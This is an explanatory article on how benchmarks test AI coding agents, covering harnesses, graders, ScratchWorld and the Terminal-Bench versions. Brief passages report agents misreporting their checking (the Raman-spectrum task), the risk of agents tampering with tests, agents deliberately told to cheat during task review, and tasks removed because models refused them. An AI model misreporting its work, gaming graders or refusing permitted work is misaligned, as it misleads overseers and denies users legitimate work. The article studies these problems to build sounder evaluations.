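# Benchmarks that test AI agents on building, extending and debugging software

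## What a programming benchmark for AI agents contains

A programming benchmark for AI agents is a set of software tasks, each with an automatic check, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system can build, repair or extend programs without help. An agent here is a language model (a program that responds to text with text, including code) that works in a loop, issuing a command or an edit, receiving the result, and repeating until it stops. Researchers place the agent in a working programming environment, give it a task that takes many steps, and score the resulting software.

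Companies quote these scores when they release new models, and some also use them in safety work. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities.

### How an agent differs from a model that answers once

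An agent can run the code it writes, read any error message and try again, whereas a model that answers a prompt only once has no way to discover a typing error in its code.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. A program around the model, called the harness (many papers call it a scaffold), sends the user's request to the model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to run the command that lists the files in a folder, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request. In a benchmark, the harness also enforces limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

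Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish a model that answers once from an agent. The model faces a single state, the prompt, and takes a single action, so the number of steps *T* equals 1. An agent acts over many steps. At step *t* the environment is in state *s_t*, which for a programming task means the contents of every file and the condition of every running process. The agent receives only an observation of that state, *o_t = O(s_t)*, and chooses an action *a_t*. The next state depends on both the current state and the action, *s_{t+1} ~ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)*. The agent's partial view matters in software because a large project can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than a model can usefully read at once, so much of an agent's work is deciding where to look.

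The loop can make a large difference with no change to the model. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of working on the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which come from real Python projects. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks when a search routine picked out files that seemed relevant and the model wrote its whole change in one reply. It solved 12.47% when it worked as an agent that could search the project, edit files and run programs. The average cost rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

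The harness also affects the score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset of the same benchmark ranged from 2.7% with an early harness that only retrieved files to 28.3% with a later one named CodeR. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, and the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect this.

### One task from prompt to score

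A task consists of an instruction, a starting state, an environment, a grader and usually a reference solution. These are often files in a folder. The *Overview* in the documentation for Harbor, a framework that runs such tests, shows a text file for the instruction and separate folders for the environment, the solution and the tests. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) shows nearly the same layout for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks.

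An invented task illustrates each part. A small Python program calculates library late fees, which are 20 cents for each day past the due date, up to a limit of $5.00. The program multiplies the number of days late by 20 and takes the smaller of that number and 500 as the fee in cents. This produces a bug when a book is returned early. A book returned three days early counts as minus three days late, so the borrower is charged minus 60 cents.

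The instruction is the text the agent reads: "The monthly report shows negative fees for members who return books early. An early return should cost nothing." The environment is an isolated computer, usually a container (a sealed-off software environment that researchers can create and delete at will), with a command line and the right version of Python. The starting state is what that computer holds when the agent begins, which here is the repository (the project's folder of code) with the fault still in it. The reference solution, which the agent never sees, is a one-line change known to be correct. It raises any negative fee to zero and leaves the $5.00 limit alone.

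The grader is a set of five tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. These five tests are hidden, which means the harness prevents the agent from accessing them until the work is over.

The agent lists the files and opens the one that calculates fees. It runs the tests that the library's programmers had left in the repository, and they all pass because none of them covers an early return. The agent then writes a short script to calculate the fee for a book returned three days early, and gets minus 60. It rewrites the faulty line to take the larger of zero and 20 times the number of days late. Its script now prints zero, and the old tests still pass. The agent reports that it has fixed the negative fees, and stops. The grader then runs the hidden tests on the edited files. The table gives the fee, in cents, that each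 version of the program produces.

| Hidden test | Right answer | Starting code | Agent's version | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book 3 days early | 0 | −60 (fail) | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| Report total, one book 3 days early and one 5 days late | 100 | 40 (fail) | 100 (pass) | 100 (pass) |
| Book on its due date | 0 | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| Book 2 days late | 40 | 40 (pass) | 40 (pass) | 40 (pass) |
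| Book 40 days late | 500 | 500 (pass) | 800 (fail) | 500 (pass) |

The tests in the first two rows are fail-to-pass tests. They fail on the starting code and should pass once the job is done, so they check that the agent solved the problem in the instruction. The other three are pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it. They check that the agent broke nothing. Here the agent did break something, because its new line leaves out the $5.00 limit and a borrower 40 days late now owes $8.00.

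The task counts as failed because both sets of tests must pass in full. A benchmark that also reports partial scores would credit the agent with passing four of the five tests. The agent's final message doesn't affect the score. Anthropic similarly distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a seat, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

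The tests are hidden because an agent that could read these five tests could write a program that returns the five right answers without calculating anything. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) explains why benchmarks run tests instead of comparing the agent's code with the reference solution line by line. Too many different programs do the same thing for a comparison of texts to allow for all of them. When Chen and colleagues scored their model's programs by textual similarity to the reference, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

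The reference solution is still useful for testing the grader. Before any agent attempts the library task, its builder should run the hidden tests on the reference solution and confirm that they all pass, which shows that the task has a solution and that the grader accepts it. The builder should also run the tests on the untouched starting code and confirm that some fail. Otherwise, an agent could score by doing nothing. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *See, Plan, Snap*, required both checks for every task in ScratchWorld, their benchmark for the children's programming language Scratch. A grader can pass both checks and still reject solutions that are just as good as the one its builder had in mind.

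The headline number of most benchmarks is the success rate, also called the resolved rate. Each task *i* gets a mark *u_i* of 1 if every required check passes and 0 otherwise, and the success rate over *N* tasks is the average of the marks:

*success rate = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_N) / N × 100%*

GPT-4 Turbo's score of 12.47% above means that it passed 286 of 2,294 tasks. An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run several attempts, or trials, and report how often the agent succeeds.

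### Debug, extend, create and compute

Programming tasks differ in what the agent starts with and in what must be true at the end.

- A debug task starts with broken code. At the end the fault has gone and whatever worked before still works. The library task is an example.
- An extend task starts with working code and a request for something new. At the end the new behaviour exists alongside the old. The library might want an option to print its fee report in a second currency.
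- A create task starts with an empty workspace and a description. At the end there is a program that behaves as described, such as the whole fee calculator written from nothing.
- A compute task states a calculation. At the end the program gets it right, or gets it right fast enough: the total fees on fifty million loans, say, in under ten seconds.

The four names come from ScratchWorld, where Zhang and colleagues grouped debugging and extending as ways of modifying a program, and creating and computing as ways of authoring one. Their compute tasks test only correctness, while the definition used here also includes speed.

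The type of task affects which tests the grader needs. Debug and extend tasks start with working behaviour that the agent must not break, so they need pass-to-pass tests. Build tasks start with an empty workspace, where every meaningful test fails. *FeatureBench* (2026) turns the same functionality into both an extend task and a build task by changing the starting state. Its first level has the agent add the functionality to an existing repository, and its second has the agent build it from scratch.

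Real tasks mix the types. The problems in SWE-bench come from issues, the notes that users file on a software project's website. An issue may report a bug or request a feature, and sometimes it is hard to tell which. OpenAI describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it. This might have been a fault, or the programmers might have intended it. The project added a warning that the setting would be removed, and the hidden test checks for that warning, so what looked like a debugging task became a small extension.

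A single task can also involve several types of work. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a create task in which an agent builds a small web service that reports the ten most visited addresses in a server's log. The agent writes the service and its tests, finds that a malformed line in the log makes one test fail, then repairs its code. Most of its later steps are debugging. Other tasks don't fit well into any of the four categories, such as those in *SWE-NFI* (2026), where the agent improves existing code without changing what it does. The types are best understood as descriptions of where a task starts and ends, not of the skills it requires.

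### From single functions to whole programs

HumanEval, the benchmark that set the pattern, did not involve agents. Chen and colleagues published it in 2021 with 164 short Python problems, each requiring a single function and checked by an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where solutions to many existing exercises were already public. Their model Codex solved 28.8%, and GPT-3 solved none. Leading models now score above 95%, according to the reference site labindex, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Jimenez and colleagues moved to whole repositories with SWE-bench in 2023 because a HumanEval problem takes only a few lines to solve, while a real repair can mean finding a small error somewhere in thousands of files. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code,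 and the best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, was 80.9%. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the subset, because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) identifies another limit of repository benchmarks: the software already exists, so the agent never has to design any. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 removed the existing code. Commit0 (2025) and NL2Repo-Bench (2026), according to *Doc2Harness* (2026), have models reconstruct released libraries. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give the agent a finished program and its documentation, without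 the source code, and have it write a program that behaves the same way. When they released the benchmark in May 2026, none of nine models had fully solved any of its 200 tasks. Benchmarks also began to cover long projects, because developers keep building on what they wrote before. In *FeatureArc* (2026), published in October, the agent takes one feature through successive stages recovered from a real project's history, extending its own earlier code each time, so a poor decision in the first stage is still present in the last.

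## One benchmark in full: building programs in Scratch

Zhang and colleagues released ScratchWorld in February 2026. It is small enough to describe in full, with 83 tasks in four categories: 20 create, 20 debug, 18 extend and 25 compute. In Scratch, the programmer snaps blocks together on screen instead of typing code. For example, one block moves a character (a "sprite") ten steps, and another repeats the blocks inside it. Clicking a green flag starts the program.

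The four task types follow the last two stages of Use-Modify-Create, a teaching framework in which pupils first run other people's programs, then change them, and finally write their own.

### Making the tasks

Human experts wrote the first create and compute tasks by hand. For debug and extend tasks, Zhang and colleagues used eight of Scratch's official starter projects, including a Pong game, a maze and a circuit simulation. Ten of the 38 resulting tasks are based on the maze.

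Language models then proposed more tasks. DeepSeek-V3 suggested ideas for create and compute tasks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, read each starter project as text and was prompted for five ways to break it and five ways to extend it. After people had checked the ideas, Copilot drafted a grading script for each task, and experts corrected the scripts and built the reference projects.

In one debug task, the Pong paddle no longer follows the mouse properly. One extend task starts with a game where a cat flies past buildings, and the agent has to add a power-up that slows the buildings. In one create task, the agent has to make a balloon that jumps to a random spot and adds a point whenever the player clicks it. Compute tasks include sorting five numbers and checking whether a word is a palindrome.

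Each grading script had to accept the reference project and reject a corrupted version. For a debug task, the corrupted version was the starting project with its bug. For the other task types, Zhang and colleagues created it by removing the blocks the tests were meant to check. This check is more demanding than running the tests on an empty workspace because it catches tests that don't cover the intended feature.

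The tasks are short compared with professional software but long for an agent that places one block at a time. A solution changes 9.14 blocks on average, and the largest adds 32. Compute tasks need 16.96 blocks on average. In the *ScratchWorld* code repository, the Compute tasks are in a folder named "mbpp", also the name of a 2021 set of Python exercises, so many of these algorithms were probably in models' training data, though not as blocks.

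### Dragging blocks or issuing commands

An agent can attempt every task in two ways. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call primitive mode, it controls the Scratch editor as a person would. Each turn it receives a screenshot and a numbered list of the buttons, blocks and text fields on the screen, with their positions. It replies with one action, such as clicking, dragging or typing. To add a block, the agent has to find it in the menu, drag it out and release it close enough to the right neighbour for the two to snap together.

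In composite mode, the agent receives the program as indented text with a number for each block, and never sees the screen. It replies with commands such as `add_block`, `connect_blocks` and `delete_block`. The harness carries these out exactly, so a block ends up in the wrong place only if the agent specifies the wrong place.

The instruction, the starting project and the tests are the same in both modes. An agent that solves a task with commands but fails it by dragging could evidently work out the program, so the failure must lie somewhere in operating the editor. The modes also differ in what the agent sees, as well as in how it acts. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which also keeps goals, starting states and final checks fixed while changing the interface, concludes that agents receive different representations of what they can do. In ScratchWorld, the text version lists the existing blocks in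 order, while an agent that drags has to work out the same structure from a crowded screen.

The command mode has one disadvantage, which is that it has no command for running the program, so the agent has to submit its work without testing it. An agent that drags blocks can click the green flag and watch the program run. Lin and Zhang's results in *ScratchWorld* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name, suggest that working without a trial run is a real handicap. They asked seven leading models to predict what Scratch programs would do next. Even with the full program in view, the best model scored 55.4% on their measure of correctly predicted changes.

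The repository's example commands also limit both modes to 50 steps. That allows about three steps per block in an average compute task, which leaves few steps for repeating a drag that missed.

### Tests that read a running program

When the agent has finished, a script in the browser starts the project and reads its state from the Scratch virtual machine, the component that runs the blocks. The script can read any sprite's position and any variable's value, and it can supply input. For the Pong task, it moves the mouse to five horizontal positions from −200 to 200 and checks each time that the paddle comes within 10 pixels of the mouse. Any arrangement of blocks that makes the paddle follow the mouse will pass.

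Random behaviour needs looser checks. One create task asks for jellyfish that appear at random points along the bottom of the screen, rise, and vanish at the top. Its tests require that there are at least three jellyfish, that they start in different positions, that two of them rise at least 50 pixels, and that at least one disappears near the top. Appearance is harder to test this way. *Raven* (2026) describes a system that grades pupils' Scratch projects from video using a language model, partly to judge visual behaviour and partly to allow for the many ways pupils build the same thing.

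Besides the success rate, ScratchWorld reports a partial success rate, the average share of tests passed per task. If task *i* has *M_i* tests and the agent passes *m_i* of them, then over *N* tasks,

*partial success rate = (1/N) × (m_1/M_1 + … + m_N/M_N) × 100%*

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks and passes 4 of 4 tests on one, 3 of 4 on another and 0 of 5 on the last. Its success rate is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 33.3%. Its partial success rate is (1 + 0.75 + 0)/3, or 58.3%. Pooling all 13 tests would give 7/13, or 53.8%. The partial success rate is averaged over tasks instead so that each task counts equally, regardless of how many tests it has.

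An agent can earn partial credit for doing nothing. In one debug task, a lightbulb stays dark even when the circuit is complete and the switch is on. The tests check that the bulb stays off with only two of the three connections made, lights when everything is connected and switched on, and stays off when the switch is off. The unchanged program passes two of these three tests because its bulb never lights. Tests like these may explain why UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for controlling screens, solved no tasks by dragging but still had a partial success rate of 9.88%.

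### Results by task type

The table gives success rates in per cent for the three main commercial models, all from 2025, and for one of them with an add-on called Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). AWM saves procedures from successful attempts so that the agent can reuse them.

| Agent | Mode | Create | Debug | Extend | Compute | All 83 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commands | 90.00 | 75.00 | 83.33 | 68.00 | 78.31 |
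| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dragging | 10.00 | 25.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.43 |
| GPT-5 | Commands | 80.00 | 65.00 | 66.67 | 44.00 | 62.65 |
| GPT-5 | Dragging | 15.00 | 40.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commands | 90.00 | 75.00 | 72.22 | 56.00 | 72.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dragging | 5.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.02 |
| AWM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commands | 90.00 | 55.00 | 55.56 | 56.00 | 63.86 |
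| AWM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dragging | 25.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 14.46 |

Zhang and colleagues compare the best score with commands, 78.31% by Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, with the best score by dragging, 14.46% by the same model with AWM. The gap is wider when the harness is held constant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone solved 65 tasks with commands and 7 by dragging.

Zhang and colleagues also write that scores fell most on create tasks. That holds for the agents with AWM and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell by 85 points on create tasks and 72 on extend tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell further on extend tasks, from 83.33% to 0, than on create tasks, from 90% to 10%. GPT-5 also fell slightly further on extend tasks, by 66.67 points against 65. For both of these models, the gap between the two drops is smaller than the 5.6 points that one extend task is worth, so the benchmark is too small to show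 which type fell more. The zeros on extend tasks are more informative, because none of the eleven combinations of model and harness tested with dragging solved any of the 18 tasks.

Performance fell least on debug tasks, probably because many need only a changed value or one moved block. GPT-5 still solved 8 of the 20 debug tasks by dragging.

The results for AWM are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helped little with dragging because the agents had few successes to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 7 solved tasks to 12. With commands, the agents had many successes to learn from, yet Claude solved 12 fewer tasks with AWM.

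### Where the dragging goes wrong

To test whether the length of the tasks explained the poor results, Zhang and colleagues built 60 tasks that each need only one drag. GPT-5 succeeded on 23.33% of them at the first attempt and on 35% within three attempts. They describe GPT-5 as the best performer, but in their table the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored slightly higher at the first attempt, with 26.67%.

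To find out which part of the drag had failed, the researchers tried drags pixel by pixel for each task and mapped every starting point that picked up the right block and every end point that joined it correctly. When they gave GPT-5 a correct starting point, its first-attempt success rose only to 26.67%, because it chose a valid end point 30% of the time. Its misses were on average 39 pixels from the nearest valid point, on a screen 1,280 pixels wide.

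Dropping a block into a slot was much easier than stacking one block on another. Given the starting point and three attempts, GPT-5 completed 73.33% of the slot tasks and 20% of the stacking tasks. A slot is a visible target, whereas the right place to release a stack depends on its height and where the agent grabbed it. Written rules for calculating the release point raised GPT-5's overall first-attempt score to 31.67%.

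The numbered list of screen elements may also have made misses more likely. Agents often gave a block's number as the destination, so the drag ended in the middle of that block, frequently outside the zone where blocks snap together. But removing the list in a trial on 24 tasks lowered GPT-5's success rate from 16.67% to 8.33%.

Misreading the screen seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of 200 questions about still screenshots. The questions were about whether two blocks were connected, whether a partly covered block was present, or what value a field contained. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perception is not the bottleneck, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers and none tests whether the model can give a position in pixels, which a drag requires.

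Small errors matter more as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a nine-step task only 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). To finish half of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 93% of the time.

The formula underestimates success on ScratchWorld. At GPT-5's success rate of 23.33% per drag, it predicts about two successes in a million attempts at nine-drag tasks, yet GPT-5 solved 11 of the 83 tasks by dragging. Some of those tasks needed few drags, and an agent that sees a block land in the wrong place can move it again. Allowing two tries at each step would raise the 90% agent's success rate to 99% per step and 91% per task. Retries help less when an agent repeats its mistakes, which GPT-5 appears to do. With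 three independent attempts at 23.33% each, at least one would succeed 55% of the time, but GPT-5 achieved 35%.

### Newer models and other visual languages

Screen control in general has improved quickly since these models came out. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, according to official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The gap between using the screen and using commands has also shrunk or reversed in some settings. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the agents that used the screen passed more of the 343 desktop tasks than an agent working from the command line, but took at least twice as long. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), the same model's scores with the screen and with commands were within four points of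 each other.

Those results may not carry over to Scratch, because most desktop work involves little dragging. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) found that only 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks need a drag. Its benchmark tests single drags, such as selecting text, resizing a shape or moving a slider. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27.7% and GPT-5.4 on 25.7%, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test is stricter than real use, because the models had to answer from one screenshot and couldn't correct a miss. Dragging also seems to improve with training, since a small open model went from 2.3% to 35.3% after Bout and colleagues trained it on examples of drags.

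Writing Scratch programs as text spares models from dragging blocks, but the programs can still be wrong. *NL2Scratch* (Do, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) had models write Scratch programs in a text notation. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote valid programs 97.6% of the time, but only 18.9% matched the description perfectly on an automatic comparison of events, actions, numbers and other details. The comparison itself probably explains much of the low figure, because 67.8% of the programs were identical to the reference.

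Tests on running programs give firmer evidence that visual languages are harder for current models. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) specifies ten game features to build in Unreal Engine, a professional tool for making video games. Agents built each feature once in C++, an ordinary text language, and once in Blueprint, Unreal's visual language of connected boxes. They could edit Blueprint through commands instead of dragging boxes, and both versions had to pass the same tests of the running game. Seven models from 2026 completed 65.7% of the C++ versions and 35.7% of the Blueprint versions with one set of editing tools, and 71.4% and 28.6% with another. The 40-minute time limit explains some of the gap, because 7 more of the 70 Blueprint attempts with the first set of tools, and 10 more with the second, passed after the deadline. On five small Blueprint jobs, such as repairing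 a door or adding a delayed movement, the same models succeeded in 34 of 35 attempts. Whole features failed more often because their parts had to work together. One feature required a character to fall more slowly while using up power, but six programs used up the power without slowing the fall.

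## The environment, the agent's tools and its budget

To compare two agents fairly, a benchmark has to test them under the same conditions. These include the time limit (40 minutes in CraftBench-UE, for example), the computer's software, memory and processors, access to the internet, and the tools that the harness gives the model.

### A computer that starts the same way every time

A container starts from an image, a saved copy of all the files it needs: the operating system, the project's code, and the packages (ready-made software from other programmers) that the code uses. Benchmark builders pin each package to an exact version because a newer version may behave differently. Every attempt starts from the same image, and the harness deletes the container afterwards, so one attempt can't affect the next.

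Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 command-line tasks. In a launch post, its team described one in which the agent had to fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. The file gave wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers, and the agent looked for the peaks in the wrong places. It said it was checking its results but accepted nonsensical values such as negative peak heights.

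Since version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, released in July 2026, the grader has run in a separate container. When the agent stops, the harness copies the agent's output files there and runs the tests on them. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests. The Terminal-Bench team can also correct a faulty test and regrade the saved files without paying for another run.

Benchmark builders also have to decide whether to give the agent internet access. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows it but tells agents not to look for solutions to the task. It also tells them how long they have. Open access may inflate scores. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that scores on another benchmark fell sharply when it restricted internet access and sealed the project's history.

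### Harbor and the review of new tasks

The Terminal-Bench team introduced Harbor, a shared format for connecting agents to benchmarks, with Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November 2025. Without a shared format, connecting *m* benchmarks to *n* agents could take a separate piece of software for every pair, or *m × n* in all. With Harbor, each benchmark needs one adapter and each agent needs one connection, or *m + n* in all. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026, so about 102 pieces of software replaced a possible 1,760. To check that an adapter had not changed a benchmark, they ran the same agent and model on the original and converted versions and compared the scores.

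Outside contributors write many of the tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the reviewers, describes how a submission gets accepted. Automatic checks cover the format and ensure the grader can't download anything during a trial. An automated reviewer then applies 35 criteria, including whether someone could work out the tests from the instruction alone. The reference solution must score 1, and doing nothing must score 0. Next, leading agents attempt the task, and people read the records of failed attempts to see whether the task is hard or merely unfair. Other agents are explicitly told to cheat. If one finds a shortcut, the contributor often has to rewrite the grader to check the final state instead of the method.

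The finished set still contained some faulty tasks. Bauer tested whether its hardest tasks were possible and found that a small number were not. In some cases the instruction conflicted with what the grader checked, or the time limit was too short for the work in the reference solution.

### What version 2.1 repaired

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that reviewers had also checked version 2.0 before its release, yet within months it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan led the work on version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. Some of the repaired tasks had more than one fault.

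In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests didn't match. In eight, the limits on time, memory or processors were too tight for correct solutions to finish reliably. In another 12, something outside the container had changed, such as a package, a website or a public data service. This is called dependency drift, and a pinned image can't prevent it if the task downloads anything while it runs. The Terminal-Bench release announcement (2026) gives the number of tasks affected by drift as nine.

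Buchanan and colleagues removed outside dependencies where they could and pinned the rest. They rerun the reference solution to catch later changes in the environment, which can make a program that used to pass fail. Fixing a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests takes more judgement, because either could be changed. The AI company Z.ai had already published its own repaired version, in which it rewrote instructions to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer.

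Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The pass rate on one of them, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80% after a repair stopped its tests from rejecting correct solutions. A few repairs lowered pass rates. The rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old grader had accepted wrong outputs after a broken build left it without its answer key.

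Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists overall scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 for 14 combinations of model and harness, 12 of which scored higher on version 2.1. The largest gain was 12.1 points, from 58.0% to 70.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The same model gained only 0.9 points, from 62.9% to 63.8%, in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. For this model, then, Terminus 2 looked like the better harness on version 2.0 and Claude Code on version 2.1. The ranking of agents changed less, with none of the 19 that Buchanan and colleagues tested moving more than three places.

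### Versions 3.0 to 4.1 and saturation

Version 2.1 became too easy despite being repaired. By September 2026, the top five entries on the official leaderboard at Harbor (2026) ranged from 85.8% to 87.4%, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. The testing company Vals AI has since archived version 2.1. Other benchmarks are saturated too. Shi and colleagues found that the best models exceeded 90% on 13 of 54 benchmarks.

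Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones, whose outputs include compiled programs, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and music scores. Version 4.0 followed in August 2026 with 66 tasks. The team removed eight tasks, two because every current model solved them five times out of five, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also fixed 19 others (Snorkel AI counts 20) and gave every task an eight-hour limit.

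The team also introduced a rule for version numbers of the form *x.y.z*:

- A new *x* means that something the agent encounters has changed, such as the tasks, instructions, tools or time limits. Every agent has to run again.
- A new *y* means that only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade saved work.
- A new *z* covers changes such as corrected documentation, and old scores stand.

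This rule is why version 4.0 was not numbered 3.1. Version 2.1 came before the rule. Its repairs changed instructions and limits, so the rule would have required a new first number. Under the rule, 4.1 should differ from 4.0 only in its grading. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1, where the top entry is Copilot Fusion at 71.2%.

The table shows six models' success rates in per cent. The scores on versions 2.1 and 3.0 are the benchmark team's own, from July 2026. The scores on 4.0 come from the leaderboard reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* in autumn 2026.

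| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models is 9.2 points on version 2.1 and 32.1 points on 4.0. All but Grok 4.5 used the same harness throughout.

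A model can lead slightly on a saturated version of a benchmark and trail far behind on a harder one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's new coding model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% on version 2.1, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. On version 4.0, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Version 4.0 may not stay hard for long. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, less than four months after Fable 5, and scored 20 points higher on it.

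### When the agent builds the environment

Terminal-Bench supplies a ready-made image, but programmers often have to set up the computer themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves this setup to the agent in 92 of its 224 tasks. All the tasks concern web backends, the programs on a server that answer requests from browsers and phone apps.

The agent works in an outer container, where it explores the project and writes the missing code. In the 92 harder tasks, it also writes the instructions for building an image. When the agent stops, the benchmark builds an inner container from the agent's files, starts the service and sends it web requests. If the service doesn't start, the agent gets no credit, however good the code is. If the library from the earlier example ran its fee calculator as a web service, a test might request the fee for a book two days late and check that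 the reply is "40".

An agent based on GPT-5 made the tasks from open-source projects. It wrote tests for part of a working service, then removed the code that implemented that part. Yang and colleagues checked the tests against the service with and without that code.

On 92 of ABC-Bench's tasks, an agent succeeds only if its service starts and then passes the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's services started about 78% of the time and, once started, passed about 80% of the time, so it succeeded on about 62% of these tasks. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also passed more than 80% of the time once their services had started, but fewer than half of their services did. A ready-made environment would probably have narrowed the gap between the three models, although the services that started may have been the easier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on the full benchmark, 63.2%. All three models date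 from 2025.

### The same model in different harnesses

A harness carries out the model's commands and determines which tools the model has, how much of a long output it sees, and what happens when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in. Terminus, the first version of Terminal-Bench's harness, gave the model only a terminal window to type into, to avoid favouring any company's models. Terminus 2 summarises the conversation when space runs low. Shi and colleagues observed that Terminus 2 also leads the model through planning, execution and completion in sequence, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave more room to go back and correct mistakes.

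Six models on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard ran both in Terminus 2 and in their maker's harness. The scores are percentages from mid-2026.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 | +3.6 |
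| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2.0 to 2.9 points, and some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance. The largest difference favours the neutral harness, so a company's own harness isn't always the best for its model.

Across many benchmarks, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of harness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses, and separated the two effects statistically. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The gap between models was wide partly because they ranged from very small to the most capable. The effect of the harness in individual cases can also be far from the average. On ABC-Bench, GPT-5 solved about 50% of tasks in the OpenHands harness and under 20% in mini-SWE-agent.

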